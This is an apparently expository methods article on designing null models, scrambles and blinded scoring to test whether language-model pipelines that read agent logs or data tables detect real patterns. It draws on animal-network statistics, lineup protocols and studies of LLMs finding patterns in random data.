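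The results depended even more on what Riedl removed from the data before shuffling. Riedl used three versions of the prompt: a plain one, one that gave each agent a persona, and one that added an instruction to think about what the others might do. The test measured synergy, which is information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide only when taken together. In an analysis that sorted guesses into three levels, Riedl first removed each agent's linear trend. The plain and persona groups then showed clear synergy (p = 0.0004 or less), and the groups with the extra instruction showed none (p = 0.991). Riedl then subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that mechanically follow a binary search. After that, only the groups with the extra instruction showed significant synergy (p = 0.025), and the other two had p-values of about 0.9 or higher.

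Riedl considers the stricter baseline the better test of coordination and attributes the earlier failure to sparse data. This may be right, since agents that independently follow the same feedback can look coordinated. But the conclusion reversed for all three prompts, and a p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons.

Swapping whole episodes avoids many of these difficulties, because both records are genuine and complete. The planner and coder example uses this null, and Geirnaert and colleagues prefer its equivalent for speech. The swapped-in record should come from a run on the same task and at the same stage. Otherwise the real pair may match better only because both agents were writing tests at the time.

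### What went wrong with animal tracking

Ecologists have long had the same problem. Two animals that often meet may seek each other's company, or they may just use the same waterhole. To separate these explanations, Spiegel and colleagues shuffled the days in each animal's track. In the shuffled tracks, each animal still visits the same places, but no longer at the same time as its companions.

Gahm, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *A wrap-around movement path randomization method to distinguish social and spatial drivers*, point out that shuffling an animal's days may make it "teleport" overnight, ending one day far from where it starts the next. They compared day shuffling with circular shifts by whole days, using simulations of 30 animals over 50 days. When the simulated animals ignored one another but their home ranges drifted steadily in one direction, both methods wrongly indicated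 that the animals were sociable. Both had paired some animals' early days with others' late days, when their positions were too far apart for them to meet, so the real number of meetings looked high by comparison.

Circular shifts gave fewer false positives than shuffling, but no single shift size worked in every case. Only the smallest shifts avoided false positives under steady drift, but small shifts produced false positives when home ranges wandered locally. Among 75 griffon vultures tracked in the Negev Desert, every bird flew with others more than either null model predicted, even with shifts of no more than a day.

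The behavior of software agents also drifts over a run. Two coding agents may both read files first, then edit them, then run tests. If the experimenter shuffles each agent's steps over the whole run, the real log will look coordinated by comparison, even if neither agent has any information about the other.

Another dispute concerned scrambles that tested the wrong claim. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether bolder animals have more companions. One common method swaps individual sightings between groups, which preserves the size of each group and the number of times each animal appears, as *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* explains. The null hypothesis is then that all animals associate at random. Farine and Carter (2021), in *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, simulated traits that had no effect on sociability. With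 this method, the traits came out as significant in 26 per cent of cases, and in up to 45 per cent with another simulation and another measure of an animal's position in the network. The swapped networks lacked the natural variation between animals, so even an irrelevant trait could appear significant by comparison.

The alternative is to keep the network fixed and shuffle the traits among the animals. This gave the correct false positive rate, about 5 per cent, but when Farine and Carter simulated bold animals that merely preferred crowded sites, 88 per cent of the tests were significant. Their solution combines the two scrambles. They subtract the median number of companions each animal has in the swapped networks from its observed number, then shuffle the traits. The false positive rates were 4.7 per cent with no effect and 10.8 per cent with the crowded sites, but the method still did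 badly on some other network measures.

Hart, Weiss and colleagues (2022) argue in *Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis* that the usual permutations don't account for the dependence between observations in a network. Farine and Carter accept that a carefully specified statistical model may be better than any permutation.

The same problem arises with a claim such as "agents running on the larger model are at the centre of the message network". The experimenter should shuffle the model labels, because shuffling who messaged whom would test whether the network has any structure, which it almost certainly does. If agents on the larger model were also more likely to be coordinators, the experimenter should shuffle labels only among agents with the same role.

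### How scrambles leak

A scramble leaks if the reader can still recover what it was supposed to remove. Chan is unusually candid about one such leak in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026). Seven agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 played a version of the strategy board game Diplomacy set in ancient China. In each round, one of them received a text from the I Ching, a Chinese book of divination, and had to interpret it before moving. The book has 64 numbered figures called hexagrams, each with a name, a judgment and a commentary.

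To test whether the text's meaning mattered, Chan shuffled its words in ten games. The code split the text at spaces, but Classical Chinese has no spaces between words, so the code treated the judgment as a single word and left it intact and readable to Claude. Chan had also deliberately kept the hexagram's number and name, such as "Peace", so only the English commentary was reliably garbled.

Removing everything but the hexagram number might not have been enough either. In six games that should have included the intact names and texts, a configuration error left them out, and the agent supplied them from memory. It correctly identified "Hexagram 18, Unknown" as Gu, or Decay.

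Chan had planned to attribute the effect to coherent content if the scrambled games resembled the control games, in which the agent received a general prompt to reflect, and to the form of the prompt if they resembled the games with the original text. They resembled neither. The state of Qi won five of the ten scrambled games, one of the ten with the original text and none of the eleven control games. Because so much of the scrambled text was still readable, the comparison can't separate content from form, and Chan says the scramble only limits the possible role of content.

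Agent logs have many similar leaks. Timestamps and step numbers reveal the original order of shuffled messages. A reply may quote the message it answers, and a language model may recognise a well-known benchmark task from a file name alone.

### When the reader notices

Garbled text can also fail in the opposite way, by changing how the reader behaves. Chan's agent wrote an average of 633 characters of reasoning per order when given scrambled text, compared with 449 for the original text and 309 for the control prompt. Chan suggests that the agent had trouble reconciling a coherent name and judgment with an incoherent commentary. The scrambled text was not a neutral substitute, although Chan's explanation is untested and each condition was a single series of games in which the agents' memories accumulated.

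An interpretation pipeline's false positive rate can look misleadingly low if the scrambled logs are obvious nonsense. Suppose a pipeline reports coordination in 1 of 40 logs with shuffled words, but in 22 of 40 logs that pair an agent with a partner from another run (invented figures). The first rate is low mostly because the language model can detect nonsense and doesn't interpret it. Users will never give the pipeline nonsense, but they may well give it logs of two agents that aren't coordinating, so the second rate is the relevant one and a null should look like an ordinary log.

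*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, November 2026) is a good example to follow. It studies agents that predict the result of each possible action before choosing one. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. At each of 1,590 decisions, the model wrote a prediction for each of four actions and then rated the actions from 1 to 9. A planning program identified the best choice.

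For the scramble, they exchanged the predictions among the four actions so that none stayed with its own. Every prediction was still fluent, in the model's own style, and about a plausible action in the same house. The only thing wrong with it was the action it belonged to. Excluding predictions that stay in place matters with so few items, because an ordinary random shuffle of four leaves one where it was on average. (A Monte Carlo p-value, though, needs fully random shuffles.)

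| Notes the model read | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| General text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Its own predictions | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Its predictions, exchanged between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true results | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Exchanging the predictions made the choices worse, so the notes do affect the models' choices. But a prediction attached to the wrong action misleads the model, so the scramble did worse than having no notes. If Chen and Chen had run only this control, they would have concluded that a model's own predictions improve its choices by 4 to 8 percentage points, whereas the other controls show no improvement. An experiment that uses a scramble like this also needs a neutral control.

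The predictions did help over whole games. Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.3 per cent of 134 new games with its own predictions, 81.3 per cent without notes and 76.1 per cent with exchanged predictions. The 14.2-point difference between own and exchanged predictions therefore combines a 9-point gain from the model's own predictions with a loss of about 5 points from the exchanged ones.

### Checks before using a scrambled file

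1. **Compare it with the original, field by field.** Count how many items are unchanged or still in their old place, and do this separately for each language and type of field. This would have caught Chan's unshuffled Chinese at once.
2. **Measure what it should keep.** For a time series, compare the range of values and the autocorrelation at several lags. For a transcript, compare the lengths of messages and how often each agent speaks.
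3. **Try to undo the scramble.** Give a language model some of the scrambled files and ask it to restore the original order or find the true partner. If it succeeds, ask for the clue it used. Remove the clue if it is a timestamp or a quotation, but not if it is the very relationship that the claim is about.
4. **See whether it looks ordinary.** Mix real and scrambled files, and ask the pipeline's language model which ones somebody has altered and why. Answers such as "the reply ignores the request" are harmless if the claim is about replies. Answers such as "the text is garbled" mean that the experimenter needs another scramble. Refusals and unusually long readings are also warning signs.
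5. **Check that the scrambles differ from one another.** Count how many arrangements are possible. If the code works by making many small swaps, start it several times and check that the results settle in the same range. Hart, Franks and colleagues (2022), in *Why Datastream Permutations Need Diagnostics*, warn that such permutations can be severely unreliable without checks of this kind.
6. **Test a claim that is certainly false.** Farine and Carter recommend giving each individual a random trait and running the whole analysis on it, many times over. For agents, the trait could be a random number attached to each name. If much more than 5 per cent of these traits come out as significant at a threshold of 0.05, the scramble doesn't match the claim.

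## Turning written readings into something that can be tested

A Monte Carlo test compares numbers, but a pipeline that reads logs usually returns a paragraph. Somebody has to turn each paragraph into a number, in the same way for the real log and the nulls. There are four main ways to do this.

| Method | What the scorer does | What guessing achieves | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
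| Rating | Marks how strongly the reading makes the claim | The same average for real logs and nulls | The scorer may respond to style |
| Prediction | Predicts unseen data from the reading alone | The accuracy without any reading | The reading may only describe what most such logs have in common |
| Matching | Picks the reading's source from several logs | One correct pick in as many tries as there are logs | The reading may identify the log but misinterpret it |
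| Lineup | Picks the real data from a set of nulls | One correct pick in as many tries as there are panels | The real data may stand out for an irrelevant reason |

### Rating the claim

The scorer takes one claim, such as "the coder responds to the planner", and marks every reading for it. For example, the scorer might give 0 if the reading denies the claim or doesn't mention it, 1 if it calls the claim possible, 2 if it asserts it, and 3 if it also cites events that support it. The test statistic is the average mark. Rewolinski and colleagues use a finer scale of the same kind, from 0 to 100.

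The pipeline's prompt has to offer "no pattern" as an acceptable answer, so that the wording doesn't presuppose a pattern.

Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, reanalysed an experiment with charts that offered this option. Fifty-nine people looked at sets of four charts. In half the sets one chart came from a different statistical model, and in the other half all four came from the same one. Participants could pick a chart or answer that they saw no difference. One of them picked a chart in 36 of the 48 sets with an odd one out, and in 15 of the 48 sets without. Signal detection theory turns these two rates, $H = 0.75$ and $F = 0.3125$, into a measure of sensitivity and a measure of bias:

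$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This participant had a $d'$ of 1.16, where 0 would mean no ability to tell the two kinds of set apart. The bias $c$ was −0.09, a very slight inclination to see differences. (Any pick counted as a yes, even if it was the wrong chart.)

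Two other participants had similar sensitivity with three of the four colour schemes, but one of them answered "no difference" much more often. Adding "report only clear patterns" to a pipeline's prompt could likewise lower both its false positive rate and its detection rate without making it any better at telling real logs from nulls.

### Predicting unseen data

A reading that describes something real should help predict data the pipeline hasn't seen. To test this, the experimenter holds back part of the record, runs the pipeline on the rest, and gives only the reading to a separate predictor, as in auto-interpretability scoring.

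Suppose the reading is "after a failed test, the coder goes back to the planner's last message", and the predictor gets 70 per cent of the coder's next actions right with it (the figures are invented). If the predictor gets 66 per cent right with no reading and 69 per cent with a reading of another run, most of its success comes from general patterns in how coding agents behave, and only one percentage point comes from anything particular to this log.

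A reading such as "the agents are building trust" may be true but predict nothing definite. Good prediction doesn't guarantee a meaningful reading either. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) studied topic models, statistical models that describe documents as mixtures of "topics", each a set of words with probabilities. The type of model that usually predicted unseen documents best had the topics that made the least sense to people.

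### Matching readings to their sources

To measure whether topics made sense, Chang and colleagues invented a test called word intrusion.

1. Choose a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. The second condition prevents people from spotting the intruder just because it is rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask several people which one doesn't belong.
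4. Record the share of people who pick the intruder. Guessing would give one in six.

Most people quickly see that "apple" doesn't belong with "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". But one topic from a collection of *New York Times* articles consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". When eight people looked for the word that didn't belong, seven picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words. An experimenter could test an SAE feature similarly, by mixing five passages that activate it with one that doesn't. If people can't find the odd passage, there is little point in asking a language model to label the feature.

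Word intrusion tests whether the words in a group belong together, but not whether the group describes any particular document. Chang and colleagues tested that with topic intrusion. They showed people a document's title and opening sentences with four topics, three that the model had assigned to the document and one that it hadn't, and asked which one didn't belong. People's choices matched the model's assignments well for the Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

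A scorer can test a set of written readings by trying to match them all to their source data. For example, if a pipeline reads ten logs of the same task, the scorer has to pair the ten readings with the ten logs. Guessing gets one pair right on average, however many logs there are, and the chance of getting four or more right is about 1.9 per cent. A pipeline that writes "the agents are coordinating" about every log can't do better than guessing. Before the scorer sees the readings, the experimenter should remove file names, dates and quotations that would reveal which log each reading describes.

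A scorer may also be able to match readings of scrambled logs to their sources, because each scrambled log is different. Correct matching therefore shows that the readings depend on the input, but the input could still be noise.

### The Rorschach and the lineup

The other methods need a claim or a source to score against. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) wanted to test discoveries that nobody had specified in advance, such as an unexpected cluster in a chart. They treat the analyst as a black box that takes in charts and reports discoveries. If the analyst also examines null charts, any discoveries reported there are false, so the count includes every kind of false discovery, even kinds that nobody thought to list. This approach also suits a language model that might report anything from coordination to sabotage.

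They call their first protocol the Rorschach, after the inkblot test.

1. An administrator who hasn't seen the real data generates a series of nulls and decides what background information the reader may have.
2. A program inserts the real data at a random place in the series, with a known probability, so that neither the administrator nor the reader knows whether it is there. The R function in *The Rorschach protocol* lets the user set this probability.
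3. The reader examines each item and reports any structure, saying what kind it is.
4. The administrator works out the reader's false positive rate on the nulls.

The second step is needed because a reader who knew that every item was a null might stop looking. The list of false discoveries is also useful because it shows which patterns the reader tends to invent. But the Rorschach doesn't give a p-value for a particular finding, so the second protocol, the lineup, is designed to provide one.

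1. Generate 19 nulls.
2. Have a program put the real data in a random position among them.
3. Ask a reader who has never seen the real data which of the 20 panels is most different from the rest.
4. If the reader picks the real data, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

This is a Monte Carlo test with 19 null runs, in which the reader's judgement replaces the test statistic. The reader doesn't have to explain the choice, but the experimenter should ask for a reason, because the real log may stand out only by being longer. Buja and colleagues warn that analysts can take the test only once with the same data, because they will remember the real chart.

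Twenty full agent logs may be too much for one person to read. The experimenter can instead run the pipeline on all 20, present the written readings as a lineup, and ask the person which one gives the best evidence of the claimed pattern. This tests the whole pipeline, though a wrong pick won't show whether the real log had no structure or the pipeline missed it.

### Why five runs are not five readers

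Several readers can give stronger evidence than one. In an invented example, five people look at the same 20-panel lineup without conferring, and three pick the real data. If each had one chance in 20 of doing so, independently of the others, the probability of three or more correct picks would be

$$P(X \ge 3) = \sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^{j}\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{5-j} \approx 0.0012.$$

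(Buja and colleagues give the same method, but their paper prints $P(X \le k)$ where it should have $P(X \ge k)$.)

Yet people who look at the same lineup aren't fully independent, because the same odd panel can attract all of them. Vanderplas and Hofmann (2019), in *Statistical Lineups for Bayesians*, report a lineup made entirely of nulls in which 11 of 14 people chose the same panel. If that panel had held the real data, the binomial formula for 20 panels would have put the probability of so many people choosing it by chance at one in several hundred billion.

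They therefore let some panels be more eye-catching than others. For $K$ readers and $m$ panels, the probability of at least $x$ correct picks becomes

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{j=x}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\frac{B\big(j+\alpha,\;K-j+(m-1)\alpha\big)}{B\big(\alpha,\;(m-1)\alpha\big)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, and a small $\alpha$ means that picks pile up on a few panels. Vanderplas and Hofmann found that values of $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.1 fit most earlier studies. With these values, three correct picks out of five have a p-value of 0.03 to 0.04 instead of 0.001. The correction can change a conclusion. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) describes a lineup of election results in which 12 of 72 people picked the real chart. The binomial p-value is about 0.0002, but with $\alpha = 0.07$ it is about 0.1.

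Five runs of one language model are less independent than five people. The runs share weights and a prompt, so a panel that looks odd in one run will probably look odd in the next. If the runs always agree, five correct picks are no more evidence than one, and the p-value is 0.05. The binomial formula, which assumes independent picks, would give about 3 in 10 million.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repeated runs agree. Seven open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families judged whether answers matched a reference, ten times per answer. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, $N$ ratings carry as much information as

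$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, $\rho$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More runs hardly help, since $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$.

Using different models helps only a little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the same formula, applied to their errors, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. To test whether this happened because some items are hard for every model, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, measured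 by how much people disagreed about them. The average correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so shared difficulty explains little of the original correlation.

Using fresh nulls for every run is an improvement, and the R functions in *P-value calculations* treat that case separately. But the real log is still the same each time. If a perfectly consistent model picks the real log in five lineups with fresh nulls, it has picked the log over 95 nulls, so the p-value is 1/96.

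It is better to use five different real logs, each with its own nulls. If the claim is false, even a single model then has an independent 1 in 20 chance of picking the real log in each lineup. Three correct picks out of five therefore have a p-value of 0.001, although the result applies to the five logs together and not to any one of them.

### Blinding

The reader and the scorer must not know which input is real. Someone who expects coordination in the real log will read "the coder then opened the file" as a response to the planner in that log and as a coincidence in a null log. A language model can be biased in the same way by a prompt that mentions the hypothesis or by a file named `real_run.json`.

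1. Write the rubric, including borderline cases and the rule for "no pattern", before anyone has seen a reading of the real log. Practise on nulls and on logs that won't be part of the test.
2. Have a script give every input a random code and store the key where neither the reader nor the scorer can open it.
3. Run the pipeline on each input in a new session, with the same prompt.
4. Shuffle the readings and score them all.
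5. Open the key only when the scores are final.

If the rubric turns out to be bad, the experimenter can rewrite it but then has to score every reading again, and should use new logs, as with a rewritten prompt.

The scorer still needs to see the log behind each reading, without being told whether the reading is real or null. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that what a language-model judge was shown mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though their prices differed at least tenfold. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to be consistent with, they became worse than the originals on two kinds of task.

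### Testing the scorer

A scorer is a measuring instrument, and it can be wrong in two ways. It can accept a reading that doesn't meet the rubric, with probability $\varepsilon_0$, or reject one that does, with probability $\varepsilon_1$. If a share $\theta$ of the readings really make the claim, the scorer will report a share of

$$\theta(1-\varepsilon_1) + (1-\theta)\varepsilon_0.$$

As an invented example, suppose a pipeline reports coordination in 10 per cent of nulls, and the scorer has $\varepsilon_0 = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$. The measured false positive rate will be 27 per cent, mostly because of the scorer's errors. An experimenter who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $\theta$ and recover the 10 per cent.

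Taking a majority vote over repeated ratings stops working when the scorer can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The smallest model that Zhang and Martinez tested, gemma-3-1b-it, accepted about 88 per cent of the right answers but also 79 per cent of the wrong ones. A majority vote over its ten ratings would still accept most wrong answers.

To estimate the error rates, the experimenter needs readings that people have already scored. These should include well-written readings that are wrong and clumsy readings that are right, because otherwise a scorer that only responds to good writing may look accurate. The experimenter can get well-written wrong readings by attaching a reading to another log from the same task.

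A scorer that rewards clarity as well as accuracy can pass readings of noise. For example, a judge might give up to 6 points for clarity and 4 for accuracy, with a pass mark of 6 (invented figures). A language model writes about a scrambled log as clearly as about a real one, so its reading gets 6 points for clarity and passes with nothing right. Comparing the average scores of real and scrambled logs would remove those 6 points, as long as the writing is equally good in both. If the pipeline writes longer or more confident readings of real logs, the difference in style will look like evidence that it found real structure.

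Human examiners ran into this problem when language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), the examiners found "cardinal errors" in written judgments and worried that "deceptive fluency" could mislead inexperienced lawyers. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more than 3,500 words, with contradictions and invented legal provisions. Another language model's scores differed substantially from the examiners'. Published labels can have similar faults. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a benchmark item whose official label gives 2 points to "no", the correct answer to a simple question, and 4 to a jumble of unrelated questions. This is only one item, but a judge tuned to agree with such labels would learn to reward length.

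A scorer may also mark a reading for plausibility instead of checking it against the log. *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026) replaced the reference answers that judges were supposed to use. The judges became less accurate when the new reference contradicted their beliefs, but did almost as well as before when it agreed with them. So they could follow the procedure, but tended to trust their own knowledge over the reference. A scorer of agent logs might likewise accept "the coder followed the plan" because coders usually do.

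Another check is to damage the input gradually and see whether performance falls. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, did this in March 2026 with GPT-5-mini, which had to predict the label or value of each item after seeing 20 solved examples. They added typing errors and dropped words in texts, and added random noise to the numbers in tables. For each dataset they ran every noise level five times, fitted the line

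$$\text{performance} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{noise level} + \text{error},$$

and tested whether $\beta_1$ was below zero.

Accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets, but on only 49 of 138 classification tasks with tables. Performance fell on 5 of the 21 tasks that required predicting a number from a table. The count of 49 may be too high, because a task counted if it responded to either of two kinds of noise, each tested at a threshold of 0.05. If the two tests were independent, about 13 of the 138 tasks would have passed by chance even if none had responded to the noise.

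Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model may have relied on shortcuts or memorised associations instead of the numbers it was given. Accuracy could also have held steady because the model was already guessing, or because it used the non-numeric columns, which the noise left unchanged. Tasks where noise made no difference had a lower median accuracy on clean data (0.618 against 0.691), but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. A lack of response to noise is still a reason to check whether the model uses the data at all.

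The text result gives limited reassurance about scoring readings, because typing errors spoil the style as well as the meaning. A judge that rewarded only fluency would also give lower marks as the errors accumulated. A better test keeps the prose fluent and replaces a quarter, then half, then all of a reading's claims with claims from a reading of another log. If the marks stay the same, the judge isn't checking the claims against the log.

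## What happens when language models analyse data with no signal

Researchers have tested language models on data with no signal, including short lists of random numbers, shuffled tables and simulated financial markets. In most of these experiments, the models reported patterns more often than a standard statistical test would. The difference depends heavily on the prompt, and an instruction that reduces false positives can also make a model miss real patterns.

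### Invented rules for random numbers

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) ran one of the simplest tests. "Idola tribus" is Francis Bacon's term for errors common to all people, such as seeing more order in the world than there is. The researchers showed five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked them to explain the regularity in one sentence. Some series were arithmetic or geometric, some were regular except for one number off by 1, and 100 were random numbers between 1 and 99.

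The models explained every arithmetic series correctly, but they usually gave a rule for the random numbers too. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, OpenAI o3's rule was that each number comes from reversing the digits of the previous one and then alternately adding or subtracting 29. This works for the first step (45 + 29 = 74) but fails at the second (47 − 29 = 18, not 24).

The prompt presupposed a pattern, so the researchers added a sentence saying that the model could call the series random and repeated the test. The table gives the share of the 100 random series that each model did not call random.

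| Model | Original prompt | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 17% |
| o3 | 72% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking | 83% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 14% |

For four of the models, most of the invented rules disappeared once "random" was an acceptable answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed much less. The new sentence also changed how o4-mini treated series that were regular apart from one number. With the original prompt, it never called them random. With the new one, it did so for 59 of the 100 series whose gaps grew steadily apart from one error. Ishikawa and colleagues count these answers as correct because no simple rule fits such a series exactly, but a user looking for approximate patterns would count them as misses.

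They also count an invented rule as a success if it fits all five numbers. For example, o3 described 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 as two interleaved series, one falling by 27 and the other rising by 24. The description is accurate, but the numbers were random, so it is a false positive. Some rule will always fit, because a polynomial of degree four can pass through any five points. A rule is evidence of structure only if it predicts the sixth number or is much simpler than the list. The interleaved rule is barely simpler than the list, because it needs four numbers, two starting values and two steps, to describe five.

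When o3 later judged the answers, it rejected 48 of the 100 it had given for random series. It could therefore have caught many of its errors by checking its answers. It was a fairly reliable judge, since in a trial with 21 descriptions it disagreed with the researchers only once about whether an answer was acceptable.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, with 100 people per task. In one task, participants read 26 statements about one group of animals and 13 about another, then chose a teammate from either group. The same share of statements, about 69 per cent, described good behaviour in each group. People chose from the group with fewer statements 46 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 12 per cent of the time.

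This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers excluded answers that declined to choose and because a preference for the better-documented group can be reasonable. Someone who starts with no opinion about either group (a uniform prior, in Bayesian terms) would estimate the share of good behaviour at 19/28, or 67.9 per cent, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7 per cent, for the smaller. If every run of a model shares such a slight preference, the percentages will be extreme even though the two estimates barely differ.

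In another task, which provides better evidence, people and GPT-5.2 rated how strongly two events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". When the evidence was ambiguous, people gave an average of 4.3. GPT-5.2 gave 6.2, almost as high as the 7.0 it gave when records confirmed a connection. It did respond to evidence, since its average was 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection.

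### The Yes check and the Overlap check

Users who give an agent a table usually want it to answer a particular question. In April 2026, Rewolinski and colleagues proposed two checks for this case. Both compare the agent's answers on the real table with its answers on a shuffled one.

1. Make a null by shuffling each column separately, so that no variable is related to any other. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) had already used this null to measure the false positive rate of agents that test hypotheses.
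2. Prepare five harmless changes: add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with labels such as `feature1`, swap the column names around, tell the agent that the answer is surely yes, or tell it that the answer is surely no. None of these should change a competent analyst's conclusion.
3. Run the agent 20 times with each change, on both the real and the shuffled table. This gives 100 answers for each table, each between 0 (no) and 100 (yes).
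4. Apply the Yes check, which tests whether the average answer on the real table is above 50. Draw 100 answers at random from the 100 observed, with replacement, and take their mean. Repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of means at or below 50, with 1 added to both counts as in the Monte Carlo formula.
5. Apply the Overlap check. Fit a smooth curve to each set of answers and calculate the area that lies under both:

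$$\text{OVL} = \int_0^{100} \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{null}}(x)\big)\,dx.$$

The overlap is 0 if the agent never gives similar answers to the two tables, and 1 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution. For example, if the agent always answers 20 on the shuffled table, but on the real table answers 20 in three runs out of ten and 70 in the other seven, the overlap is 0.3. Rewolinski and colleagues require a p-value below 0.05 for the Yes check and an overlap below 0.2 for the Overlap check. Together the checks allow four verdicts.

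| | Overlap check passed | Overlap check failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes check passed** | The positive conclusion is stable | The positive conclusion may not come from the data |
| **Yes check failed** | There is some signal, but too little for a yes | Nothing supports a positive conclusion |

### Results for eleven datasets

The researchers tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from published research. Five passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check.

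| Question | Average, shuffled | Average, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do referees give darker-skinned footballers more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
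| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check |
| Do group size and location decide contests between capuchin groups? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
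| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

The agent usually answered no on shuffled data, where every average is well below 50. Single runs were much less reliable. At least one run gave a positive answer on each of the 11 real datasets, including the six that failed at least one check.

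Rewolinski and colleagues use the mortgage and school datasets to show why both checks are needed. The two datasets have similar averages on the real data, and both pass the Yes check. But the school answers overlap much more with the answers on shuffled data, so they trust only the mortgage conclusion.

The verdict on the school data seems too harsh. The agent's average answer rose by 39 points from the shuffled to the real table, compared with 24 points for mortgages, so the agent clearly responded to the data. The overlap is high mainly because its answers on the real table vary so much (standard deviation 20 points) that some are as low as its answers on shuffled data. The problem is therefore instability, and the agent may well have found a real relationship. The Yes check supports the school result more strongly than the mortgage result (p = 0.0016 against 0.023), and only the school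 result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 11 datasets.

The p-value of the Yes check describes the agent's average answer, not the evidence about mortgages. After 100 runs, the mortgage average is 2.1 standard errors above 50. If the average stayed the same over 400 runs, it would be 4.2 standard errors above 50, although the table would contain no more information. Very few runs can also mislead. If an agent runs three times and every answer is above 50, every resampled mean is above 50 too, so the p-value is about 0.0001. For 8 of the 11 datasets, 5 to 10 runs gave the same verdict as 100 runs more than 95 per cent of the time, but the mortgage verdict needed about 100 runs.

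Failing both checks doesn't show that the data contain no signal, because a scale from no to yes can't distinguish "no relationship" from "the reverse relationship". For example, when the question is whether having children reduces affairs, an agent that finds the opposite relationship should answer no, just as it should on shuffled data.

To see how the checks respond to a known amount of signal, the researchers replaced each outcome with a simulated one. They fitted a linear regression to the real data, took its predictions $\hat{Y}$, and added random noise with a standard deviation of

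$$\sigma = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{Y})\,\frac{1-\text{PVE}}{\text{PVE}}},$$

where PVE is the share of variance that the signal explains. With a share of 10 per cent the noise is three times as large as the signal, and with 1 per cent it is about ten times as large. When the outcome was pure noise, all the datasets failed both checks. As the signal grew, answers generally became more positive and overlapped less with the null. The exceptions were the questions about affairs and page layout, where the signal ran against the question.

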